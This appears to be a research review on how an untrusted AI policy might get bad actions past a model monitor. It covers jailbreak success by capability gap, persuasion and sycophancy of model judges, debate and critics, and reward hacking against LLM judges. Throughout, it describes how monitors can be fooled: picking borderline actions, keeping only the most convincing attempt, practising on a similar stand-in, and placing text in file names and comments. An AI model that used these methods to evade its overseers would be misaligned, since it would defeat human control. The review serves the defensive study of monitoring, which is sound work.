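Four early Meta models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3, resisted jailbreaking far better than their exam scores would suggest. For Llama 2 7B, which scored about 0.21 on the exam, the typical curve predicts that the study's strongest attacker would have a 97% success rate. The curve fitted to Llama 2 7B itself predicts about 12%, although that fit is poor.

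The constant c, which describes how an attacker fares against a target of equal ability, varies widely between targets. Such an attacker would succeed on about 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B and about 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. Differences between targets can therefore matter more than a large difference in ability. Panfilov and colleagues attribute strong resistance to heavy safety tuning and note that Llama 3 appears to have been trained against attacks. Meta's later Llama 3.1 models are less resistant. An equally able attacker would succeed on about 39% of requests against the 8B version and 82% against the 70B version.

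This suggests that a developer could train a small model to resist a much stronger one, which would help anyone who wants a weak but reliable monitor. But attack success rates don't measure how many harmless requests the same model refuses. A model can resist attacks simply by refusing very readily, and such a model would have a high false-alarm rate as a monitor. The early Llama models would be a useful precedent only if they resisted attacks without refusing much legitimate work.

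### What the attackers gained from feedback

Panfilov and colleagues used four attack methods, which differed in how much the attacker could learn and how much the target could remember. In two of them, the attacker revised its attempts based on earlier replies, while the target had no memory of earlier attempts, much like a stateless monitor. In a third, the two models held a continuous conversation that both could see. In the fourth, the attacker made 25 separate attempts without learning from any of them.

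The method without learning was the least effective overall, as expected if feedback helps. It did relatively better against the best-protected targets, perhaps because their replies gave the attacker little to learn from. The two methods in which the attacker learned and the target forgot did better overall than the continuous conversation, which had the advantage only against some of the more robust targets.

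Targets that forgot earlier attempts were still not safe, because the attacker kept its own record of them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, since the methods also gave the attackers different instructions. Even so, it fits the expectation that clearing the monitor's memory does not weaken an attacking policy that remembers its failures.

Memory can also help the target. In a further test, Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed reminder to every message the target received. It told the target to refuse if any earlier message had sought or encouraged something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only 5 of 900 replies reached the top score, and the average peak score fell to 2.6, compared with 4.0 in the main experiment. A target that had forgotten the conversation could not have followed this instruction. The attacker did not know about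 the reminder, so it could not prepare for it. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder made targets refuse harmless requests.

In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same but used more capable models as the judge, which scores the reply to each attempt and passes the score to the attacker. With better judges, the top-ranked attempt succeeded more often, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed. More accurate scores helped to choose among the attempts but did not help the attacker write better ones.

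The attacker still read the target's full replies, so the result does not mean attackers can do without feedback. The two attackers tested, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, were also small, and a stronger model might make better use of accurate scores.

Choosing the right attempt to submit could matter more for a policy facing a monitor than it did in the experiment. An attacker with 25 tries and no penalty for failure can submit them all. If the first alarm ends the run, the policy would do best to submit only its most promising attempt, and accurately predicting the monitor's response beforehand would raise its chance of success.

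### What an attack success rate measures

The two studies give quite different impressions of how well Llama 3.1 70B resists jailbreaks. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, it was among the most resistant targets and gave top-scoring replies to a third of the requests, although it had forty chances to fail on each. According to the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, an attacker no more capable than the model would succeed on about 82% of requests in 25 tries. The studies used different requests, attacks, instructions to the target and thresholds for success, so both figures depend on the experimental setup as well as the model.

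Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare jailbreak success rates that do not measure the same thing, as when they compare the best of many tries using one method with a single try using another. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

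Because requests differ in difficulty, the average success rate on a single try does not determine the success rate after many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness in a model's answers. Across most settings, the average single-try success rate stayed almost flat, while the rates for individual requests became much more spread out. A single-try test can therefore miss a change that matters a great deal under repeated probing.

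Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate depends on how success is judged. They ran eight attacks against three small open models and evaluated the results in three ways. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. For one of the targets, 31 of the 50 selected replies merely repeated the request.

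The number and arrangement of tries mattered almost as much. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another 64% to 32% on one target. When they limited both attacks to five replies and cut the leading attack from five parallel searches to one, it trailed 16% to 66%. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

In a third test, the researchers used no attack. Llama 2 7B, one of the models that had resisted stronger attackers, refused all 50 harmful requests when each was sent once. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at a common default level of randomness. For 50% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the stricter judge counted as harmful. A researcher who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42%. Panfilov and colleagues had switched randomness off and given the model a safety instruction, which may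 explain part of the contrast with the earlier result. This is a further reason to make a monitor's verdicts deterministic.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge gave the top score to 1% of harmless replies at random, a request with 360 replies would count as broken 97% of the time even if no target ever misbehaved. Hagendorff and colleagues' headline figure is also 97%, but their other results make an error rate that high unlikely. Claude 4 Sonnet gave 40 replies to each of 70 requests. At a 1% error rate, about 23 of those requests would have received a false top score, but only two received any top score. The judges might still have made more mistakes on other targets, whose replies were less often plain refusals.

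### From harmful text to verdicts

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers state what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and what conditions the attacker works under. An attack on a monitor would succeed if the monitor passed an action that an expert would have flagged. The goals would be harmful actions that a policy could use, and the conditions would include the number of tries, the feedback after each one and the consequences of an alarm. The jailbreak experiments differ on all three points.

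The targets in these experiments had to write something harmful at length. A monitor could be easier to mislead because it only has to answer "allow". But it could also be harder to mislead, because it has one narrow task and can be instructed to block when in doubt, while a general assistant has to help whoever is writing to it. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger. They also measure only failures in which a target breaks its rules, not errors of judgement such as those that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode.

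The attackers could also write whatever they liked to the target. A policy has less freedom if the monitor sees its actions but not its prose, as in auto mode, because the action that reaches the monitor must still do the harm. Attacks that depend on conversation would be much less effective against such a monitor, though the policy can still put text in file names, code comments and the commands themselves.

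The attackers in these experiments faced no penalty for failed attempts. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, targets refused about 20% of all messages, and the attacker could continue after each refusal. If replies were independent, the chance of getting a top-scoring reply within ten messages would be 21% at the rate for drugs and 56% at the rate for cybercrime. Ending the conversation at the first refusal would reduce these chances to about 10% and 27%. These figures are only a rough guide because real conversations build on earlier messages, but they suggest that this rule would roughly halve the attackers' success.

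All the attackers were also instructed to attack, so their success shows that they can jailbreak another model, not that they would try to without instructions. Panfilov and colleagues even retrained their attackers to undo their safety training, because safety-trained models often refuse to take part. This is a reasonable way to represent a worst-case untrusted policy.

Hagendorff and colleagues left their attackers' safety training in place, and three of the four still succeeded. The training did have some effect, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified that it had achieved a jailbreak, raised ethical objections and stopped. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more. Ordinary safety training therefore does not reliably stop a model from attacking another when someone instructs it to.

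Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them with much stronger ones. If the capability curve still holds, jailbreak success depends on the capability gap between the policy and the monitor. A developer who upgrades the policy but keeps the old monitor widens that gap. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, because outsiders could use it as an attacker. A developer has the same reason to retest the monitor before using it to monitor a stronger policy.

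## Experiments in which models persuade models that judge

An untrusted AI may be able to get a bad action approved just by describing it persuasively. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models mark work, decide legal cases or defend an answer while someone tries to change their verdict. None of them tested a monitor watching an agent, but they show how far wording alone can change a model's judgement.

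### Persuasive wording in wrong answers

Persuasive language doesn't change whether a mathematical solution is correct, so any effect it has on the score is an error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, measured this effect on 14 judge models. They took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes, and had people check the results. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive language in one of seven styles from classical rhetoric, such as flattery, without changing the mathematics.

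Every judge gave higher scores in at least some of the tests. Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest average rise on any benchmark was 8%, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The judges were already generous without persuasion. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions about 4.1 out of 5 on average and GPT-4o about 3.0, although some of that may be fair partial credit.

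For each style, Hwang and colleagues average only the cases in which scores rose. The scores GPT-4o gave rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of style and benchmark, and across all 42 they fell by about 0.7% on average. One style lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, while another raised them on five. A persuader that picked a style without seeing the scores would have gained nothing on average from this judge, but one that could see them and learn which style worked would have gained a little.

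Larger judges were not reliably safer. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more of the tests than the 8B version did. Combining two styles had a stronger effect than using one. The ten most effective pairs raised the scores of Qwen 2.5 14B by 3% to 11%, depending on the benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues tested two remedies on Qwen 2.5 14B, using one benchmark. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some persuasion styles but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a score tended to make score inflation worse, because the judge included the persuasive claims in its explanation. Hiding the agent's prose from the monitor, as Anthropic does in auto mode, should be more dependable than a warning.

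A shift of a few percent matters less for a monitor that answers only "allow" or "alarm", because it changes the verdict only on actions near the threshold. But a policy with a rough estimate of the threshold could choose such actions.

### Competing arguments on questions without a settled answer

A monitor often has to decide questions with no established answer, such as whether a user's earlier remark amounts to consent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied similar questions in law, using 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model judges, with various reasoning settings, then decided each case from the facts and one argument per side.

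With no correct answers to compare against, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the outcome depended on which model had written the argument. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so two advocates should each win about half the time before a judge that ignores their arguments. If they win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / (2n),

which is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, which means that the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the pairing that divided each judge most, it won between 63% and 91%.

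A low score can mean that a judge relies on its own analysis, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the arguments, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To separate these two explanations, the researchers let each judge decide the case alone and then showed it only an argument for the opposite side. The argument came either as a new request or as a reply in a conversation that contained the judge's earlier decision. The table shows how often the judges changed sides, with ranges covering two reasoning settings per model.

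| Judge | Fresh request | Reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed sides about 80% of the time in both versions, so its low persuadability score did not reflect firm judgement.

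In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the two Claude models were far easier to persuade when they could see their own earlier decision, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards agreeing with users. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen were harder to persuade when they could see theirs. Clearing a monitor's memory of past exchanges could therefore protect one model and weaken another, so a developer would have to test the particular model. A model that changed sides in this experiment was not necessarily wrong, because either decision was defensible.

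Suttle and Lillis also asked whether the judges responded to an argument's legal content or its form. They gave some advocates a summary of the points the real parties had made. An advocate with the summary beat the same advocate without it in all eight comparisons, winning between 51% and 68% of the time, so content played some part. But much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from how they built or presented their case. If it had come from content alone, giving every advocate the summary should have closed most of the gap between strong and weak ones. Persuadability did fall with 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

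It is less clear whether that advantage reflects better reasoning or just a style that models rate highly. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both preferred GPT-5.1's overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their judgments are a weak standard of comparison.

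### Giving way under repeated disagreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the effect of a single objection by replaying the same conversations with and without one line of disagreement and subtracting the answer changes that happened without it. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven recent models.

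On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often. The effect was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the default monitor in auto mode, and there was no effect on Claude Opus 5. The effect on Sonnet 5 depended heavily on how certain it had been. It was 92 points on ten questions where Sonnet 5 was close to undecided, and still 17.5 points where it had given the same answer 21 times in a row. *Who Flips?* (2026) likewise reports that models which hedged in their first answer were more likely to abandon it. A policy trying to persuade its monitor would therefore do best to pick borderline actions.

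A model that changes its answer under pressure is sometimes correcting a mistake. In arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection, and it corrected wrong answers far more often than it gave up right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work, and when given an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A monitor needs some of Sonnet 4.6's flexibility, because one that never reconsidered could not correct a false alarm.

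*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give way when the objections continue. A model played a mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. There were 100 questions that contained a false premise and 100 that rested on a stereotype. A model counted as giving way only if it asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, and a human annotator agreed with it on 88% of a sample. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had given way by a given turn. The figures for false premises include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model failed to state the correct position at the start.

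| Model | False premise: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

From these figures we can calculate the average chance that a model gives way on the next turn if it has held out so far. For Sonnet 5 on false premises, this was about 12% per turn up to turn 5, 8% from there to turn 10, and 2.5% after that. For GPT-5.6 Terra it was about 6.5%, 6% and 3% over the same periods. Repeated jailbreak attempts show the same slowdown, because the easiest cases succeed early. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance of giving way instead rose from about 15% per turn in the first period to 32% in the second, which suggests that the effect of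 the pressure accumulated.

The persistent user succeeded more often when it adapted its arguments to the model's replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 20% of the false-premise questions by turn 5 when Tang and colleagues used a fixed script of objections. This rose to 33% when the user chose from the same four kinds of argument but adapted them to each reply, and to 50% when it had a wider choice of arguments. Clearing the monitor's memory would prevent pressure from building up, but it would not stop an untrusted AI from adapting in this way.

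Repeated challenges do not always sway a model more than a single one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared single and repeated challenges to five models that handle both images and text. Grok 4.2 gave way in its reasoning 37% of the time under a single challenge but only 11% under repeated ones, while Mistral Small 4 stayed near 60% in both.

Monitors may resist persuasion better than these assistants did. In the four models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the cases where the model gave way, depending on the model and type of question. The models often seem to have conceded without being convinced, as an assistant might to placate a user. A monitor told that the other party is an untrusted agent has less reason to placate it. The models also resisted stereotypes better than false facts, perhaps because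 safety training covers stereotypes. If so, training a monitor to hold its ground might also help.

### Two models arguing before a weaker judge

Persuasive skill can also make a judge more accurate. The evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask the model questions.

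In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested consultancy and debate on questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The arguing models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time in the same three conditions.

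The researchers then made the arguing models more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. A policy that drafted several explanations for an action and submitted the most convincing one would be in the consultant's position.

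Later work found that debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the debaters had no text to quote that the judge couldn't see, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone. More persuasive debaters still improved accuracy slightly. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made no difference or made results worse, consistent with what Hwang and colleagues found.

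Debate has helped human judges more consistently than model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Panels of model judges did no better than single ones. When the panel members were copies of the same model, those in a correct minority gave up the correct answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted it.

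### Why an opponent matters

A simple mathematical model shows why persuasive skill can help the judge in a debate but hurt it when there is only one advocate. Suppose the evidence favours the true answer by an amount e, a skilled advocate adds an amount s to whichever side it argues, and the judge picks the side with the higher total. In a debate between equally skilled advocates, s cancels out, so the true answer wins whenever e is above zero. A lone advocate for the false answer wins whenever s is greater than e, so a persuasive enough advocate can outweigh evidence of any strength.

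In the simple model, making both debaters more skilled changes nothing. Khan and colleagues found that it helped, which suggests that skilled debaters also brought out more of the evidence. Their study of human judges' mistakes supports this. After debates, judges most often erred because the debater with the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. After consultancies, they most often erred because they failed to get the crucial quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Such a consultant has a reason to leave that evidence out, and there is no opponent with a reason to produce it.

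*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that accepting or rejecting a single model's answer has the structure of consultancy. A policy that explains its own action to a monitor is in the same position as a consultant, because nobody else in the exchange has an interest in pointing out what the explanation omits. Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to a policy defending its own work. Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether the consultants were right or wrong.

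The comparison with consultancy is somewhat too pessimistic for a monitor that sees the policy's actual commands. Those commands are a record the policy cannot invent, much like the verified quotations in the story experiment. Khan and colleagues warn that without such verification, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story to fit it.

A developer could supply the missing opponent by adding a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on coding and logic problems. One strong model proposed a solution, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. A single critique gave almost all of the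 benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the solution itself much less often after reading the critique. A useful critic therefore has to be better than the judge at spotting errors, which in a monitored system would often mean using another untrusted model. A trusted model that good could serve as the monitor itself, if the developer could afford to run it. An untrusted critic helps only if it does not collude with the policy.

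## Experiments in which an evaluator's feedback is exploited

In the jailbreak and persuasion experiments, researchers told one model to influence another. A model can also end up exploiting its evaluator without being told to, simply by revising its work in response to scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it should measure stays the same or falls. It can happen within a conversation, where the model reads the scores, or in training, where the scores change the model itself.

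### Essays revised to suit a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect within a conversation. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, whose only task was to improve the essay, rewrote it and sent it back to the judge. This continued for five rounds. Some runs used GPT-3.5 in both roles, and others used GPT-4.

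Three people rated each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions. Another copy of the judge scored each version without access to the history, and the author never received its scores.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly. After the revisions began, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined. Scores from the copy of the judge without the history stayed close to the human ratings.

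Both judges were copies of the same model and read the same essays, so the inflated scores must have come from the conversation around the essays. The effect resembles gradual persuasion more than a jailbreak, because an essay that worked as a jailbreak would probably have fooled both judges.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the judge and the author each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The researchers suggest that two copies of one model reading the same text misinterpret the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards.

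GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores exceeded the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings also rose towards the end.

This is encouraging for a stateless monitor, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when an author revises its work to suit a stateless judge. The copy without the history gave the author no feedback, and every judge that did give feedback saw at least one earlier round. The study also used models from 2023 on a single task with no correct answer, and the author had no hidden aim. A policy and its monitor are usually different models, which may share fewer misreadings than two copies of GPT-3.5.

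Seeing an earlier low score can also make a judge harsher. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a low score. The earlier score was random. Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often and GPT-4.1 14 points less often, although the average effect on code reviews was close to zero. On a company's labelled data, showing the judge an incorrect earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made.

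A monitor that has a memory of its past alarms might be stricter with a policy that keeps probing, but also with an honest agent that has fixed the problem that raised the alarm. A mistaken "allow" could also affect later decisions, as when auto mode's monitor treated an earlier approval as consent to a new action.

### Revision loops with newer models

More recent experiments find that repeated revision raises scores, but often by less than it first appears. In *Review Arcade* (2026), Hatzel, Steindl and Strich had Qwen3.6 35B review 984 scientific papers and edit them in response to its own reviews. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. When the researchers had the unedited papers reviewed repeatedly, 27% scored higher and 28% lower by chance. Allowing the editor to fabricate results worked no better than cosmetic edits.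 No human reviewers rated the edited papers, so some of the higher scores may reflect real improvements.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) compared revision with and without a judge's feedback. Over four rounds, the average score of patent drafts written with little reasoning rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with feedback and to 6.33 without it, so about 70% of the gain came from revision alone. A patent attorney scored 22 drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did, a larger difference than the whole gain from revision. The attorney and the judge largely agreed about which drafts had better figures, but hardly at all about which had stronger claims.

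*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a clearer case of exploitation in a self-improving system. One agent rewrote the instructions of another, which had to find software defects and explain its findings. The new instructions made every explanation use vocabulary that the judge favoured. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new instructions broke no rule, and because they were standing instructions, they affected all the agent's later work.

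Feedback can also damage honest work if the judge lacks information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the material the answers had to be consistent with. The final answers were worse than the original ones on both instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with every round. *COBALT* (2026) reports a related problem in programming, where even the newest models it tested often responded to incorrect test cases by changing correct programs.

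A monitor that explains why it blocks actions could mislead an honest agent in the same way. Hiding the agent's prose or history from the monitor helps only if the monitor still receives the information it needs, such as the limits the user has set.

### Training against a model judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge normally scores each answer separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Unlike the essay study, these experiments therefore test whether a model can learn to exploit such a judge from that judge's own verdicts.

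*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers. When the researchers continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model wrote formulaic solutions that emphasized that they were correct instead of solving the problem.

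Giving the evaluator the true answers to some of the questions prevented the collapse, but averaging the judgements of four evaluators did not. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had true answers for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. The model in training could not see which questions these were, so an empty claim of correctness risked a low reward on any question.

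The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes", which may help to explain why so few checks were enough. If that probability is 99%, the reward is about −0.01. If a check shows that the answer is wrong and the probability is 0.01%, the reward is about −9.2. A single exposed mistake can therefore have a large effect on training. For monitoring, this suggests checking a random sample of actions against information that the policy cannot predict or influence.

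*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examined whether answers that exploit one judge also work on others. Qwen3 4B answered mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the wrong answers from before and after training to other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
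|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All of three judges from different developers | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers became more convincing even to judges not used in training. They were also shorter on average than before, so the model had not just learned to write more. When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared.

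The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy depended on how often the model was wrong. A judge can wrongly pass only wrong answers, so the gap can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, its accuracy was much higher and the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

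Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review almost eliminated the problem. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was instructed to recompute the answer. A monitor could perhaps similarly write down what the user has authorised before it reads the agent's action. Zhou did not test this, and it would be harder than in mathematics, where two answers either match or do not.

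### Weak and strong judges

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for the model to learn from. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then checked the answers against the same criteria without influencing the training.

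Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. Among criteria for which the model newly gained credit during training, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Even then, judges that compared whole answers without the list of criteria preferred those from the original model. Training had made the answers more complete by the criteria but less accurate and less concise.

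In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models earned nearly perfect scores from them, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. The same thing happened with a larger judge, but later in training.

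When the judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose. But the researchers read 100 replies from one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing the task. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to guard against this did not help. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

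A model trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters could thus mislead much larger judges. The small judge resembled GPT-OSS-120B unusually closely because it had been trained on that model's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained small judges without that reasoning, models trained against those judges did not fool GPT-OSS-120B. A model would therefore benefit from practising on a stand-in that resembles the real monitor.

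### Which weaknesses training finds

A judge can have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, including nearly empty ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had earlier reported a training run in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) because the judge accepted such answers.

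Suppose the model gives a certain kind of worthless answer with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability f. If the model writes N answers in each training step, the expected number of these answers that earn a reward is

N × p × f.

Lyu and colleagues call this number the exposure. It predicted which weakness the model would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, compared with only six for the judge's acceptance rate f alone. The model had typically collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the same kind of worthless answer before exploitation took hold.

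At first, the small model they used hardly ever gave such answers, with only 19 of 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 categories. At 256 responses per step, these answers would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge accepted every one. Collecting 234 rewards would therefore take more than 8,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 300. The researchers therefore first trained the model to give worthless answers more often, and without this preparation it exploited nothing.

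Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's safety. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a closely related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the worthless answers.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so a rewarded answer has a larger effect on training when most of the others fail. A reward for a worthless answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. If an agent trained this way could rarely finish its tasks honestly, training would more strongly reinforce any trick that got past the judge.

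In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge. For example, one judge gave extra points to answers that praised themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did so sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two settings it did not exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

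Real performance could fall substantially. Training with an unbiased judge raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Learning in a conversation and learning in training

Within a conversation, a model has to read and use the feedback, and it usually gets only a few verdicts. A capable model can still learn a lot from a single explanation, because it can reason about why an attempt failed and try something it has never done before.

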